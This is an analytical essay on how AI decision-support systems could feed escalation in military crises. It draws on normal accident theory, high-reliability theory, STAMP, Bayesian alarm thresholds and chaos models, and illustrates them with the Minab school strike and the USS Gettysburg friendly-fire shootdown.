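# Interactive and nonlinear complexity in AI-supported military decisions: how small inputs and feedback can lead to unexpected escalation

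## How AI advice enters a military crisis

In a military crisis, two states confront each other with forces at hand, neither is certain what the other intends, and their leaders have to decide quickly whether to act, wait or back down. Software now helps inform these decisions by identifying objects in sensor feeds, summarizing intelligence reports and ranking possible moves. People react to its advice, the adversary reacts to them, and the software then processes the adversary's reaction. As this cycle repeats, a small error or misread signal can die out, or it can grow until it leads to fighting that neither government chose.

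### Three forms of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A government can therefore escalate a conflict while thinking it has done nothing new, if its opponent believes it has crossed a line.

Researchers usually sort escalation by what the actor intended. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described three forms in a June 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear risk. In deliberate escalation, a state means to raise the stakes, for example by using a nuclear weapon to stop a major conventional offensive. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as crossing a line. For example, a state might hack a satellite to hamper its opponent's conventional forces, and the opponent, whose nuclear forces rely on the same satellite, might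 respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody in authority intended, such as an early-warning system malfunctioning and reporting missiles that do not exist.

Escalation that starts with AI advice is somewhat harder to classify this way. Suppose that software misidentifies a military exercise as preparations to attack, and a president who believes the warning orders a strike first. This counts as accidental escalation because it began with a misidentification, even though everyone who acted did so on purpose.

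### From sensor to order

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information, or suggests options, for the person who makes the decision. Militaries have used such systems since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Early systems relied on intricate decision trees, to which specialists gradually added their knowledge. Developers now mostly train models to find patterns in large amounts of data. There are roughly four stages between a sensor reading and a leader's order, and software can contribute at each.

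Detection comes first. Image-recognition models find tanks, aircraft and weapons in live video, and other models analyse radar, thermal, acoustic or seismic signals. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) describes a complete hypothetical system for advising a leader on whether to resort to force. In its first layer, models trained on human-labelled examples monitor a network of sensors for departures from peacetime activity, such as a missile launch, weapons fire or unusual traffic on a strategic route.

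The second stage is intelligence reporting, where analysts combine detections with intercepted calls, emails, social-media posts and older records. MetaConstellation, from the American software company Palantir, merges such feeds, alerts users when conditions they have set are met, and lets them ask questions in plain English. Vendors also advertise large language models for this work. These AI systems, trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt, draft the briefings. In Assaad and Williams' imagined system, a second group of models, trained without labelled examples, searches intelligence data, press reports and transcripts for anything unusual.

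The next step is threat assessment, which means interpreting the information to predict what the adversary is about to do. According to SIPRI, predictive systems may do very well when physics determines the answer, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile, but may fail when they have to infer thoughts and intentions from actions. Threat assessment in a crisis is mostly about intentions, so AI advice is probably least reliable at the stage where mistakes are most likely to lead to fighting.

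In the last step, a prescriptive system generates courses of action and may rank them. In Assaad and Williams' design, the models that generate these options take as input the same threat analysis that the leader reads. A mistaken analysis would therefore reach the leader twice, first as a finding and then as a set of plans based on it, and the leader could mistake the plans for confirmation.

The leader can ignore all of this, and Assaad and Williams assume that human advisers offer guidance at the same time. But SIPRI points out that even software that only describes the situation may lead a reader towards escalatory conclusions through its layout, formatting and choice of words.

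### The three-way loop

These stages run in sequence from sensor to order, but the adversary's response feeds back into the sensors. In a hypothetical case, State B moves some missile launchers out of their garrison. State A's software detects the movement, rates it as probable preparation for an attack and lists dispersing A's bombers as one option. A's president disperses the bombers. B's officers, perhaps with software of their own, see bombers leaving their bases and move more launchers, which A's sensors detect. Unless someone has recorded in A's system that B was reacting to the bombers, the system counts the second movement as further evidence that B is preparing to attack.

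In a military crisis, decision-makers, the AI system that advises them, and the adversary can influence one another in several ways. Decision-makers shape the AI's advice by setting the alert conditions, choosing the data and phrasing the questions. The adversary also shapes it through actions that the sensors observe, and sometimes through deception, because SIPRI notes that machine-learning systems are particularly susceptible to attacks that corrupt their output. The two governments can also communicate without the AI system, through public statements or a hotline.

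Software acts on the adversary directly only where a state has automated its response. Erskine and Miller, in *Computer Says, "War"*, treat automated self-defence and decision support as the two general ways AI could enter a state's decision to use force. With decision support, a person still decides whether to act on the advice and can stop the loop by waiting for a second source or asking what else the launchers might be doing. The adversary can also stop it by standing down.

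### What militaries use in 2026

The most explicit public statement of intent is the AI strategy that the US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued on 9 January 2026. *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (Defense One, 2026) counts it as the department's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years. The strategy is built around seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Project Grant, is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This comes close to a plan for managing escalation with software, but the strategy does not explain how the project would work.

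Speed is the theme throughout the memo. The secretary wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and tells officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memo is evidence of what the department has ordered, but only weak evidence of what its units have in the field.

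American forces used AI advice in the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the role of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that covers nearly all of the stages above. It merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a given target, and generated courses of action down to the munitions to use. Commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems. Since late 2024 Maven had also worked with Claude, a large language model from the company Anthropic, to produce lists of targets ranked by importance. After an attack, the combined system could go through the damage reports and issue a new list within minutes. (The US military has since barred Anthropic in a dispute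 over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and others.) American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the White House.

Accounts differ on how much of the target selection the language model did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A New York Times report, which appeared in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, says that Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets.

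### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian harm, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing the harm, though it had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guards base. In September, UN-backed experts named the attack among possible American war crimes (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

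The best-documented part of the story is an outdated database record. The building had once belonged to a military site. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the analyst's digital tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry; its automated successor is years late. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected the record. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old entries against newer imagery. Commanders can also request an optional further vetting of the intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone did so in this case. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers.

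AI's role in the error is less certain, and accounts of it have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and spoke of human error in wartime. In May, Klare called AI's role unclear but cited a preliminary military assessment that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The officials listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site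 as a target. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

These accounts can be reconciled. People failed to correct the entry for years, and that could have led to the same strike without any AI. If Bloomberg's account is right, the software used the uncorrected entry to recommend a target, and worked so fast that reviewers had little time to question any single item. Critics complained about this speed at a hearing in Washington in September, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

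The case offers limited evidence about escalation. The war had already begun when the strike took place, and the published accounts trace only half of the feedback loop, from an error in a record to a strike order. They do not establish that the strike changed what Iran did next. There is also no public evidence that AI advised anyone on whether to start the war. Assaad and Williams, writing shortly before it began, knew of no decision-support system used in decisions to resort to force, except indirectly, through the intelligence that informs those decisions.

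Other countries' use of military AI is harder to describe. Assaad and Williams cite Lavender, an AI tool that Israel's forces have used since 2023 to identify targets in Gaza with minimal human oversight. Little public information is available about China's systems. SIPRI lists China among the nuclear-armed states that are investing in military AI to make faster decisions, but names no Chinese counterpart to Maven. It suggests that China is probably expanding its nuclear arsenal partly because it worries about America's advanced conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous.

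### Nuclear launch decisions

AI advice on targets or troop movements is separate from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. By SIPRI's count in 2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intend to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said so in a joint paper in 2022, and SIPRI also cites the November 2024 meeting in Lima between Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden.

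Such a commitment keeps the decision with a human but does not cover what that person reads beforehand. SIPRI's main worry is that AI advice could weaken the conditions for human judgement even when a human still decides. Software that has no nuclear role may also affect a leader's view of a nuclear threat, because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites are used to detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead.

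How much this matters depends on the country. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes, and in both countries a single leader can give the order. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. China may also require a collective decision to launch.

### Three kinds of complexity

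Assaad and Williams attribute the hazards of AI advice to three kinds of complexity. The first is software complexity. The models learn from data and work by probability, so users often cannot tell how a model reached an output and trust it too much or too little. The second, dynamic complexity, concerns speed and scale. AI spreads faster than regulators can respond, and a single recommendation may combine readings that reached the system with different delays, so it does not describe the situation at any one moment. The third, interactive and nonlinear complexity, comes from the links between the system's many parts and its surroundings. A fault in one part can set off faults in others, and the final effect can be hard to trace to its cause.

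What follows focuses on this last kind and discusses the other two where they make the links harder to see or quicker to act. Assaad and Williams illustrate this kind with the part of their hypothetical system that tracks an adversary's movements. The model was trained on peacetime civilian data, but in a crisis its users ask it about an adversary who may be preparing for war. It may misjudge the adversary's location, and a forecast of the adversary's next move based on that location will also be wrong. The leader may then use force unnecessarily, even though every component worked as designed.

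## Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The idea that several small faults can combine into an accident nobody foresaw comes mainly from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow concluded that if a system's parts interact in complex ways and people have little time or slack when something goes wrong, serious accidents will happen sooner or later, however hard people try to prevent them.

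### Perrow's two dimensions

A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. In a linear system, parts affect one another in an expected and visible order. Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, compares an assembly line with a chemical plant. A breakdown in the middle of an assembly line will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant, however, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can upset the second, even though the two seem unrelated. Complex systems also tend to have feedback loops, controls that interfere with one another, components that serve several purposes at once, and gauges that show the system's state only indirectly.

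In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly forces the next, with little slack or time to intervene. The steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order or improvise a substitute. Coupling can change over time. Air traffic control, for example, became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow flight lanes kept aircraft apart.

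A system can have either property without the other, so Perrow drew a chart with four quadrants. These are some of his examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms, "military adventures" |

Perrow worried about systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave too little time to respond. When a dam fails, there is no time to stop the water, but it is easy to understand what happened. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it has time to find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

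Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling, because nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all be faulty, so engineers add alarms, buffers and backups. These cope well with single faults, but occasionally two or more small faults interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and operators were not trained to handle. The operators cannot make sense of what they see, and tight coupling lets the problem spread before they understand it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, not because they are common.

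Perrow's model case was Three Mile Island. Four things failed there, three of which had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, because pockets of steam distorted them in a way the designers had not imagined. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and more than half of the reactor core melted. All of it might have melted if a newcomer, arriving about two hours into the accident, had not realised what was wrong.

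Perrow also noticed a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling favours central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity favours local control, because only people close to the equipment can understand an odd combination of small faults. He doubted that any organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time.

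### Counting the connections

Assaad and Williams use "interactive complexity" in a simpler sense, in which it grows with the number of components because more components mean more interactions. A system with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs. For example, 10 components have 45 pairs and 20 have 190. The number of possible groups of three grows faster still, from 120 to 1,140.

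These figures give the number of pairs that could interact, which may be far more than the number that do. An assembly line with 20 stations also has 190 pairs, but only the 19 pairs of neighbours are directly linked, and everyone on the factory floor knows which they are. But a single interacting pair can be enough to destroy a system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would mean touchdown, so the software shut down the engines too early. Both the legs and the software worked as specified, but the designers had not accounted for the legs' effect on the software.

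Adding parts to a system matters mainly because designers then have more pairs of parts to check for interactions. The danger Perrow described comes from the pairs that interact without anyone knowing, and there is no formula for calculating how many of these a system has.

### How an error could travel unseen

At this level of detail, Assaad and Williams' hypothetical advisory system has only eight parts: sensor networks, streams of intelligence, three sets of models, a threat analysis, human advisers and the leader. These make 28 pairs. An invented example shows how an error could travel along links that do not appear on a diagram of the system.

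Suppose State B sends an army convoy down a strategic road for a scheduled exercise. State A's sensors pick it up, and the detection models flag unusual traffic. These models may already have a hidden link to other systems because, as Assaad and Williams note, the same sensors may feed several systems with different purposes. If another user has just raised a sensor's sensitivity to track something else, the models may register a surge in traffic that comes partly from the new setting.

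Two hours later, a local news site reports the convoy. The models that search press reports flag the article, but the software may not link it to the convoy that the sensors have already detected. The threat analysis would then contain two warnings about one event, apparently from independent sources.

The models that propose strategies then build on this analysis and may predict that the convoy is heading for the border when it is actually going to a training ground. The resulting plan will look more precise than the warning because it includes places and times. A human adviser could catch the mistake, but probably not if their own briefing relied on the same article.

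*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, uses the term "cascading errors" for mistakes that pass from one function of a system into all the later ones. Machine learning makes these errors harder to anticipate in testing. The ICRC is also concerned about software that merges several analyses into one output, because people used to be involved in each step it replaces. The user may be left to judge only whether to rely on the system at all.

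The hypothetical system is in principle only loosely coupled, because the leader can wait for more information. The coupling would tighten if the leader believed that waiting was dangerous, for instance because B's missiles could arrive within minutes. The same software could therefore move from the lower half of Perrow's chart (loose coupling) to the upper half (tight coupling) during a crisis. Assaad and Williams think that realistic tests may be impossible until a leader has acted on the system's advice, so nobody could be sure in advance how it would behave in a crisis.

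### The USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit and survived. The second missile missed by one or two plane lengths. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the ships that night. Published accounts do not mention any AI adviser, and the incident did not escalate the conflict. It is still a useful test of Perrow's concept, because the captain had about a minute to act on a picture that the highly automated Aegis combat system had assembled from many sources.

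Several of those sources were unreliable. Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reports that this system averaged eleven faults a day in the week before the shootdown, and that it failed and was reset five times in the last five hours. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that a helicopter could land. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble.

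The planning had gaps as well. Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air and missile defence, but an officer on the carrier controlled the fighters. Of the previous 45 days, the cruiser had spent only seven with the group. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing for that night's strike on the Houthis, but the slides did not include the plan for the defending fighters. The Houthis responded to the strike sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. Later that night, people on the cruiser came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed.

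These faults interacted. A crew that knows its IFF is broken can ignore a missing reply, but the sailors on watch did not know, so a missing reply could count as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship sees 100 friendly aircraft and 100 hostile ones, and that hostile aircraft never reply. If the IFF fails on one of the friendly aircraft, then 101 aircraft do not reply, and about 1% of them are friendly. If it fails on 40, then 140 do not reply, and about 29% of them are friendly. A crew that assumes the first failure rate when the second is true will be far too confident that an aircraft that does not reply is hostile. On Gettysburg, the belief that everyone had landed also suggested that the aircraft was hostile, and the weak radar coverage left less evidence to contradict this.

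There was little time to notice a mistake. In Shukla's timeline, the cruiser detected the two aircraft at 23:23 GMT, fired the first missile at 23:24 and fired the second roughly 40 seconds later. The group worked under "command by negation", which lets a subordinate act unless a superior objects. This resolves Perrow's dilemma in favour of local control, but superiors can correct a mistake only if they notice it in time. The officer who could have stopped the engagement gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after it was first reported.

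More time might not have been enough. Perrow cites Scott Snook's study of a 1994 accident over northern Iraq, in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters. The weather was clear, and the helicopters were following an announced flight plan. The fighter pilots had some slack and used it to fly past the helicopters once for a closer look, but they took what they saw as confirmation of their mistaken identification.

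Much of what went wrong on Gettysburg was ordinary carelessness or poor preparation. Standing orders required working IFF, yet nobody reported the five resets to the strike group's commanders. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that the captain's team did not challenge him firmly enough. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they considered "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted crew members for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

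In the purest system accidents, as Perrow defines them, nobody does anything seriously wrong. This shootdown does not meet that strict standard, because the faults had been recurring for weeks and the investigators thought it entirely avoidable. But Perrow also warned that investigators are quick to blame operators, because the remedy is then better training rather than an overhaul of the system. They also seldom study places where the same conditions did not lead to an accident. A Navy officer told reporters that the software problem affecting Gettysburg's IFF was "across the board", not confined to cruisers, and that more than 30 warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, so the problem alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. On Gettysburg it coincided with a crew that did not know about it, weak radar coverage and a poorly shared plan. The shootdown is probably best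 understood as a set of ordinary lapses that became much more dangerous in combination.

### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues developed what became known as high-reliability theory by studying organisations that handle dangerous technology every day with few accidents, including American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. They attributed the good records to leaders who valued safety as well as performance, to constant learning from mistakes and near misses, and to backups for important equipment and checks. They also thought organisations could solve Perrow's dilemma by training people together until they share the same assumptions, so that a central command can trust them to act alone. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can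 call off a landing.

Gettysburg was escorting a carrier, one of the theory's standard examples, when it fired on the jets. Dulac and colleagues had suggested years earlier why the theory might not hold in such a case. The theory's researchers had observed carriers in peacetime, when the main aim was to launch and land aircraft safely and commanders could delay flights in bad weather. This slack makes carrier operations loosely coupled in Perrow's terms, so their good record does not contradict him. In combat, commanders have other goals, including speed, and much of the slack disappears. The sailor also has authority only to stop something, whereas Gettysburg's captain had authority to fire.

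The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, including some from October 1962. According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and people often failed to learn from accidents or drew lessons that made things worse. Sagan gave two reasons for these failures that Perrow had not emphasised enough. People in a complicated organisation can understand only part of what is happening, and groups within it protect their own interests, sometimes in ways that reduce safety. He later argued that backups and safety devices can themselves cause accidents.

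Sagan's evidence is stronger on how often safeguards failed than on how close the failures came to nuclear war. None of the near misses he describes led to war, which high-reliability theorists could count as a success. Perrow argues that near misses rarely become catastrophes because a catastrophe requires many conditions to coincide. He cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the same potential for disaster as the 1984 release at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Each time, the other conditions for a catastrophe on that scale were missing. The same reasoning would explain why most false alarms in a military crisis do not cause escalation, but it gives little indication of how many more can occur before one does.

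### Leveson's account of safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the assumption, which she finds in both theories, that accidents begin with something failing. Nothing failed in the usual sense on the Mars Polar Lander, for example. In her STAMP model, a system is safe as long as certain constraints on its behaviour hold, and accidents happen when they are not enforced. The constraints pass down a hierarchy, from governments and senior managers to operators and machines, while information about what is happening passes back up. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on an internal model of the thing it controls, so even a competent controller can give a disastrous order if that model is wrong.

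In a wartime example from Dulac and colleagues, pilots must always be able to identify the nationality of the aircraft and troops around them, to prevent friendly fire. For Gettysburg, a similar constraint would be to rule out that an aircraft is friendly before firing on it. The captain's model of the sky was wrong because it did not include the returning jets. His superiors' model of the ship was also wrong, because the reports of IFF trouble had not reached them. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group. Repairs under Leveson's approach could include making sure that fault reports reach the people who set the rules, and limiting a captain's freedom to fire while the IFF is unreliable. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, likewise concludes that the known faults called for tighter control from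 above.

The approach is also more hopeful than Perrow's. Dulac and colleagues accept his two dimensions but argue that the only way he considered to make a system safer was to add backups, which make it more complex. Engineers can also eliminate a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. They can prepare for an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, as they do when they equip a ship with lifeboats.

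Control of this kind may work well within one country's armed forces. In a crisis between two states, each government can constrain its own software and officers, but no higher authority can impose constraints on both. Even if each side enforces all its own rules, the two may still interact in a way that neither planned.

### Whether complexity can be measured

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised Perrow's theory more directly. He argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that it applies to very few accidents, that its vague terms make it unclear which ones, and that it is of little use for policy. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) disputed Perrow's own model case, attributing the accident to management failures. He concluded in *Issues in safety science* that the theory fails to explain any real accident and that nobody can identify a clear example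 of a high-reliability organisation.

Perrow had conceded part of this. He did not count the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or the Bhopal disaster as true system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. This leaves the theory with few confirmed cases. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that the theory is also hard to refute, because a long record without a system accident does not rule out a future one.

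Some researchers have tried to measure interactive complexity and coupling. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, notes the same complaints about imprecise definitions and attempts to quantify complexity for computer systems used in mining and other industries. Perrow cites work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported his theory. No equivalent seems to exist for military decision-support systems. Without one, a claim that AI makes a crisis "more complex" in Perrow's sense is a judgement about particular links, and its strength depends on whether someone can identify those links.

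Perrow later narrowed the scope of his theory. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers would misread the new date and that their failures would set off others around the world. Many systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Earlier repairs had helped, and Perrow also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. His theory fits single systems whose parts are rigidly connected, such as a nuclear plant, but these systems may be only loosely connected to one another.

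A crisis between two states may be tightly coupled in some parts and loosely coupled in others. Perrow's chart puts military early warning among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but "military adventures" among the loosely coupled ones. Inside State A, an error could pass from a sensor to a recommendation in minutes. It would start a war only if A's leaders acted on it and B's leaders then responded with force. Both governments can usually slow down at these points, unless they believe they have no time.

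## Nonlinearity: when a small input changes the outcome

A relation is nonlinear when the effect is not proportional to the cause. The historian Beyerchen (1992) explains in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* that a linear system's output changes in proportion to its input, and that the whole equals the sum of its parts, so an analyst can solve a problem piece by piece and add up the answers. Driving a truck at a steady speed is linear, because twice the time gives twice the distance. Loading straw onto the proverbial camel is nonlinear, because each straw does almost nothing until the load reaches the animal's limit, and then one more breaks its back.

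Writers on war and AI often use "nonlinear" for three different things. One is a threshold, the point at which a small addition changes the outcome. Another is sensitive dependence on starting conditions, which mathematicians call chaos. The third is plain uncertainty, when someone does not know a fact that matters. The difference matters because a government can locate a threshold and move it, and can reduce uncertainty by collecting information, but in a chaotic system better information improves a forecast for only a short time.

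### Thresholds and the value of an alarm

A threshold is an input value at which the output changes abruptly. Military orders often depend on one. An officer's belief that an attack is coming can grow gradually, but the bombers either stay on the ground or take off.

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of occasions when there is no attack. How much its users should trust an alarm depends on the prior probability, which is how likely they thought an attack was beforehand. If that is 0.1% in quiet times, then out of 100,000 such occasions, 100 would be attacks, and 99 of these would set off the alarm. The other 99,900 would produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

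Now suppose a crisis raises the prior probability of an attack to 5%. Out of 100,000 occasions, 5,000 would be attacks, producing 4,950 genuine alarms. The remaining 95,000 would produce 950 false alarms. An alarm would now be real about 84% of the time, although the sensor and the signal are the same.

Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply with odds. The system is 99 times as likely to sound during an attack as at any other time, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. Odds of 1 to 999 become 99 to 999, and odds of 1 to 19 become 99 to 19.

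Suppose also that State A's standing orders are to disperse its bombers whenever the probability of an attack exceeds a threshold of 50%. The last column shows what would happen if engineers cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth.

| Belief in an attack before the alarm | After an alarm (1% false-alarm rate) | Order | After an alarm (0.1% false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | Wait | 50% |
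| 0.9% | 47% | Wait | 90% |
| 1.1% | 52% | Disperse | 92% |
| 5% | 84% | Disperse | 98% |
| 20% | 96% | Disperse | 99.6% |

With the original system, the order changes when the prior passes 1%. An officer who puts the prior at 0.9% would wait, while one who puts it at 1.1% would send the bombers up. Officers who put it at 5% and 20% would both send the bombers up, even though their estimates are much further apart.

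The people in this example are right to take an alarm more seriously when they have good grounds to expect an attack. But the order depends on their prior estimate of an attack's probability, which nobody can measure and which a decision-support system may help to set. If the system's threat assessment moved a leader's estimate from 0.9% to 1.1%, the leader would probably not notice the change until an alarm came.

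Better detection can also make the remaining false alarms more convincing. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman was working in 2024 on machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software judges whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. In the invented example, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms in quiet times from 999 to about 100 in 100,000 occasions. But each remaining false alarm would leave users about 50% sure that the warning was real, up from 9%, and 50% is the threshold for dispersing the bombers. State A would need to raise its threshold when it installed the software, or it might act on false alarms that it used to ignore.

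A second sensor can help more. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, works independently and detects nothing. Silence is 99 times as likely without an attack as with one, so users divide the odds of an attack by 99, which exactly cancels the first sensor's alarm. If the second sensor also sounds, they multiply the odds by 99 again, and even the quiet-time prior of 0.1% rises to 91%. This holds only if the sensors are independent, since a second report from the same source adds nothing.

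### Chaos and the logistic map

A system is chaotic when it follows fixed rules with no element of chance, yet tiny differences in its starting conditions grow exponentially until they dominate its behaviour. Its values stay within limits but never settle into a repeating pattern.

The standard example is the logistic map, which the biologist Robert May studied as a model of animal populations. If *x* is this year's population, as a fraction between 0 and 1, then next year's is *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*). Here *r* stands for the birth rate, and the last factor holds growth back when the population is large. When *r* is 3 or less, the population settles at a fixed level. A little above 3, it alternates between two values, then between four, eight and so on as *r* rises further. Above about 3.57 it is mostly chaotic, though repeating cycles reappear at some values of *r*.

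At *r* = 4, the gap between two nearby starting points roughly doubles at each step. If one forecast starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3001, they are still close after five steps, at 0.088 and 0.086. After 12 steps they are at 0.55 and 0.15, and after 14 they are at 0.05 and 1.00. After 13 doublings, an error of 0.0001 grows to about 0.8, which makes the forecast worthless because *x* can only lie between 0 and 1.

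Reducing the initial error tenfold, to 0.00001, adds only about three useful steps to the forecast, because the error doubles at each step and so grows tenfold in just over three. Extending the forecast from 13 steps to 26 would take a measurement about 8,000 times as precise. Better measurement helps much more with a threshold. If officers could estimate the prior ten times as precisely, the range in which they were unsure which order to give would shrink to a tenth.

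The same equation is predictable at *r* = 2.5. Every starting point between 0 and 1 leads to 0.6, and near that value an error halves at each step. The equation is still nonlinear, so showing that a crisis is nonlinear does not show that it is unpredictable.

An outcome can be uncertain without chaos or a threshold. Beyerchen borrows a distinction from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré between chance that comes from many small causes, as with dice, and chance that comes from one tiny cause whose effect grows large. Statistics can deal with the first kind. A language model that gives different answers to the same question is closer to the first kind, and its inconsistency does not make a crisis chaotic.

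### Saperstein's model of the outbreak of war

The physicist Alvin Saperstein proposed in *Nature* in 1984 that war breaks out when relations between states become chaotic. He described war as a "breakdown in predictability", in which a small disturbance can have large and unforeseen effects. One of his examples, quoted in Dembart's newspaper article *Can You Calculate the Unpredictable?*, is malfunctioning early-warning radars. Saperstein hoped that a better model would let governments recognise and avoid dangerous conditions. He favoured stronger conventional forces and less dependence on nuclear weapons.

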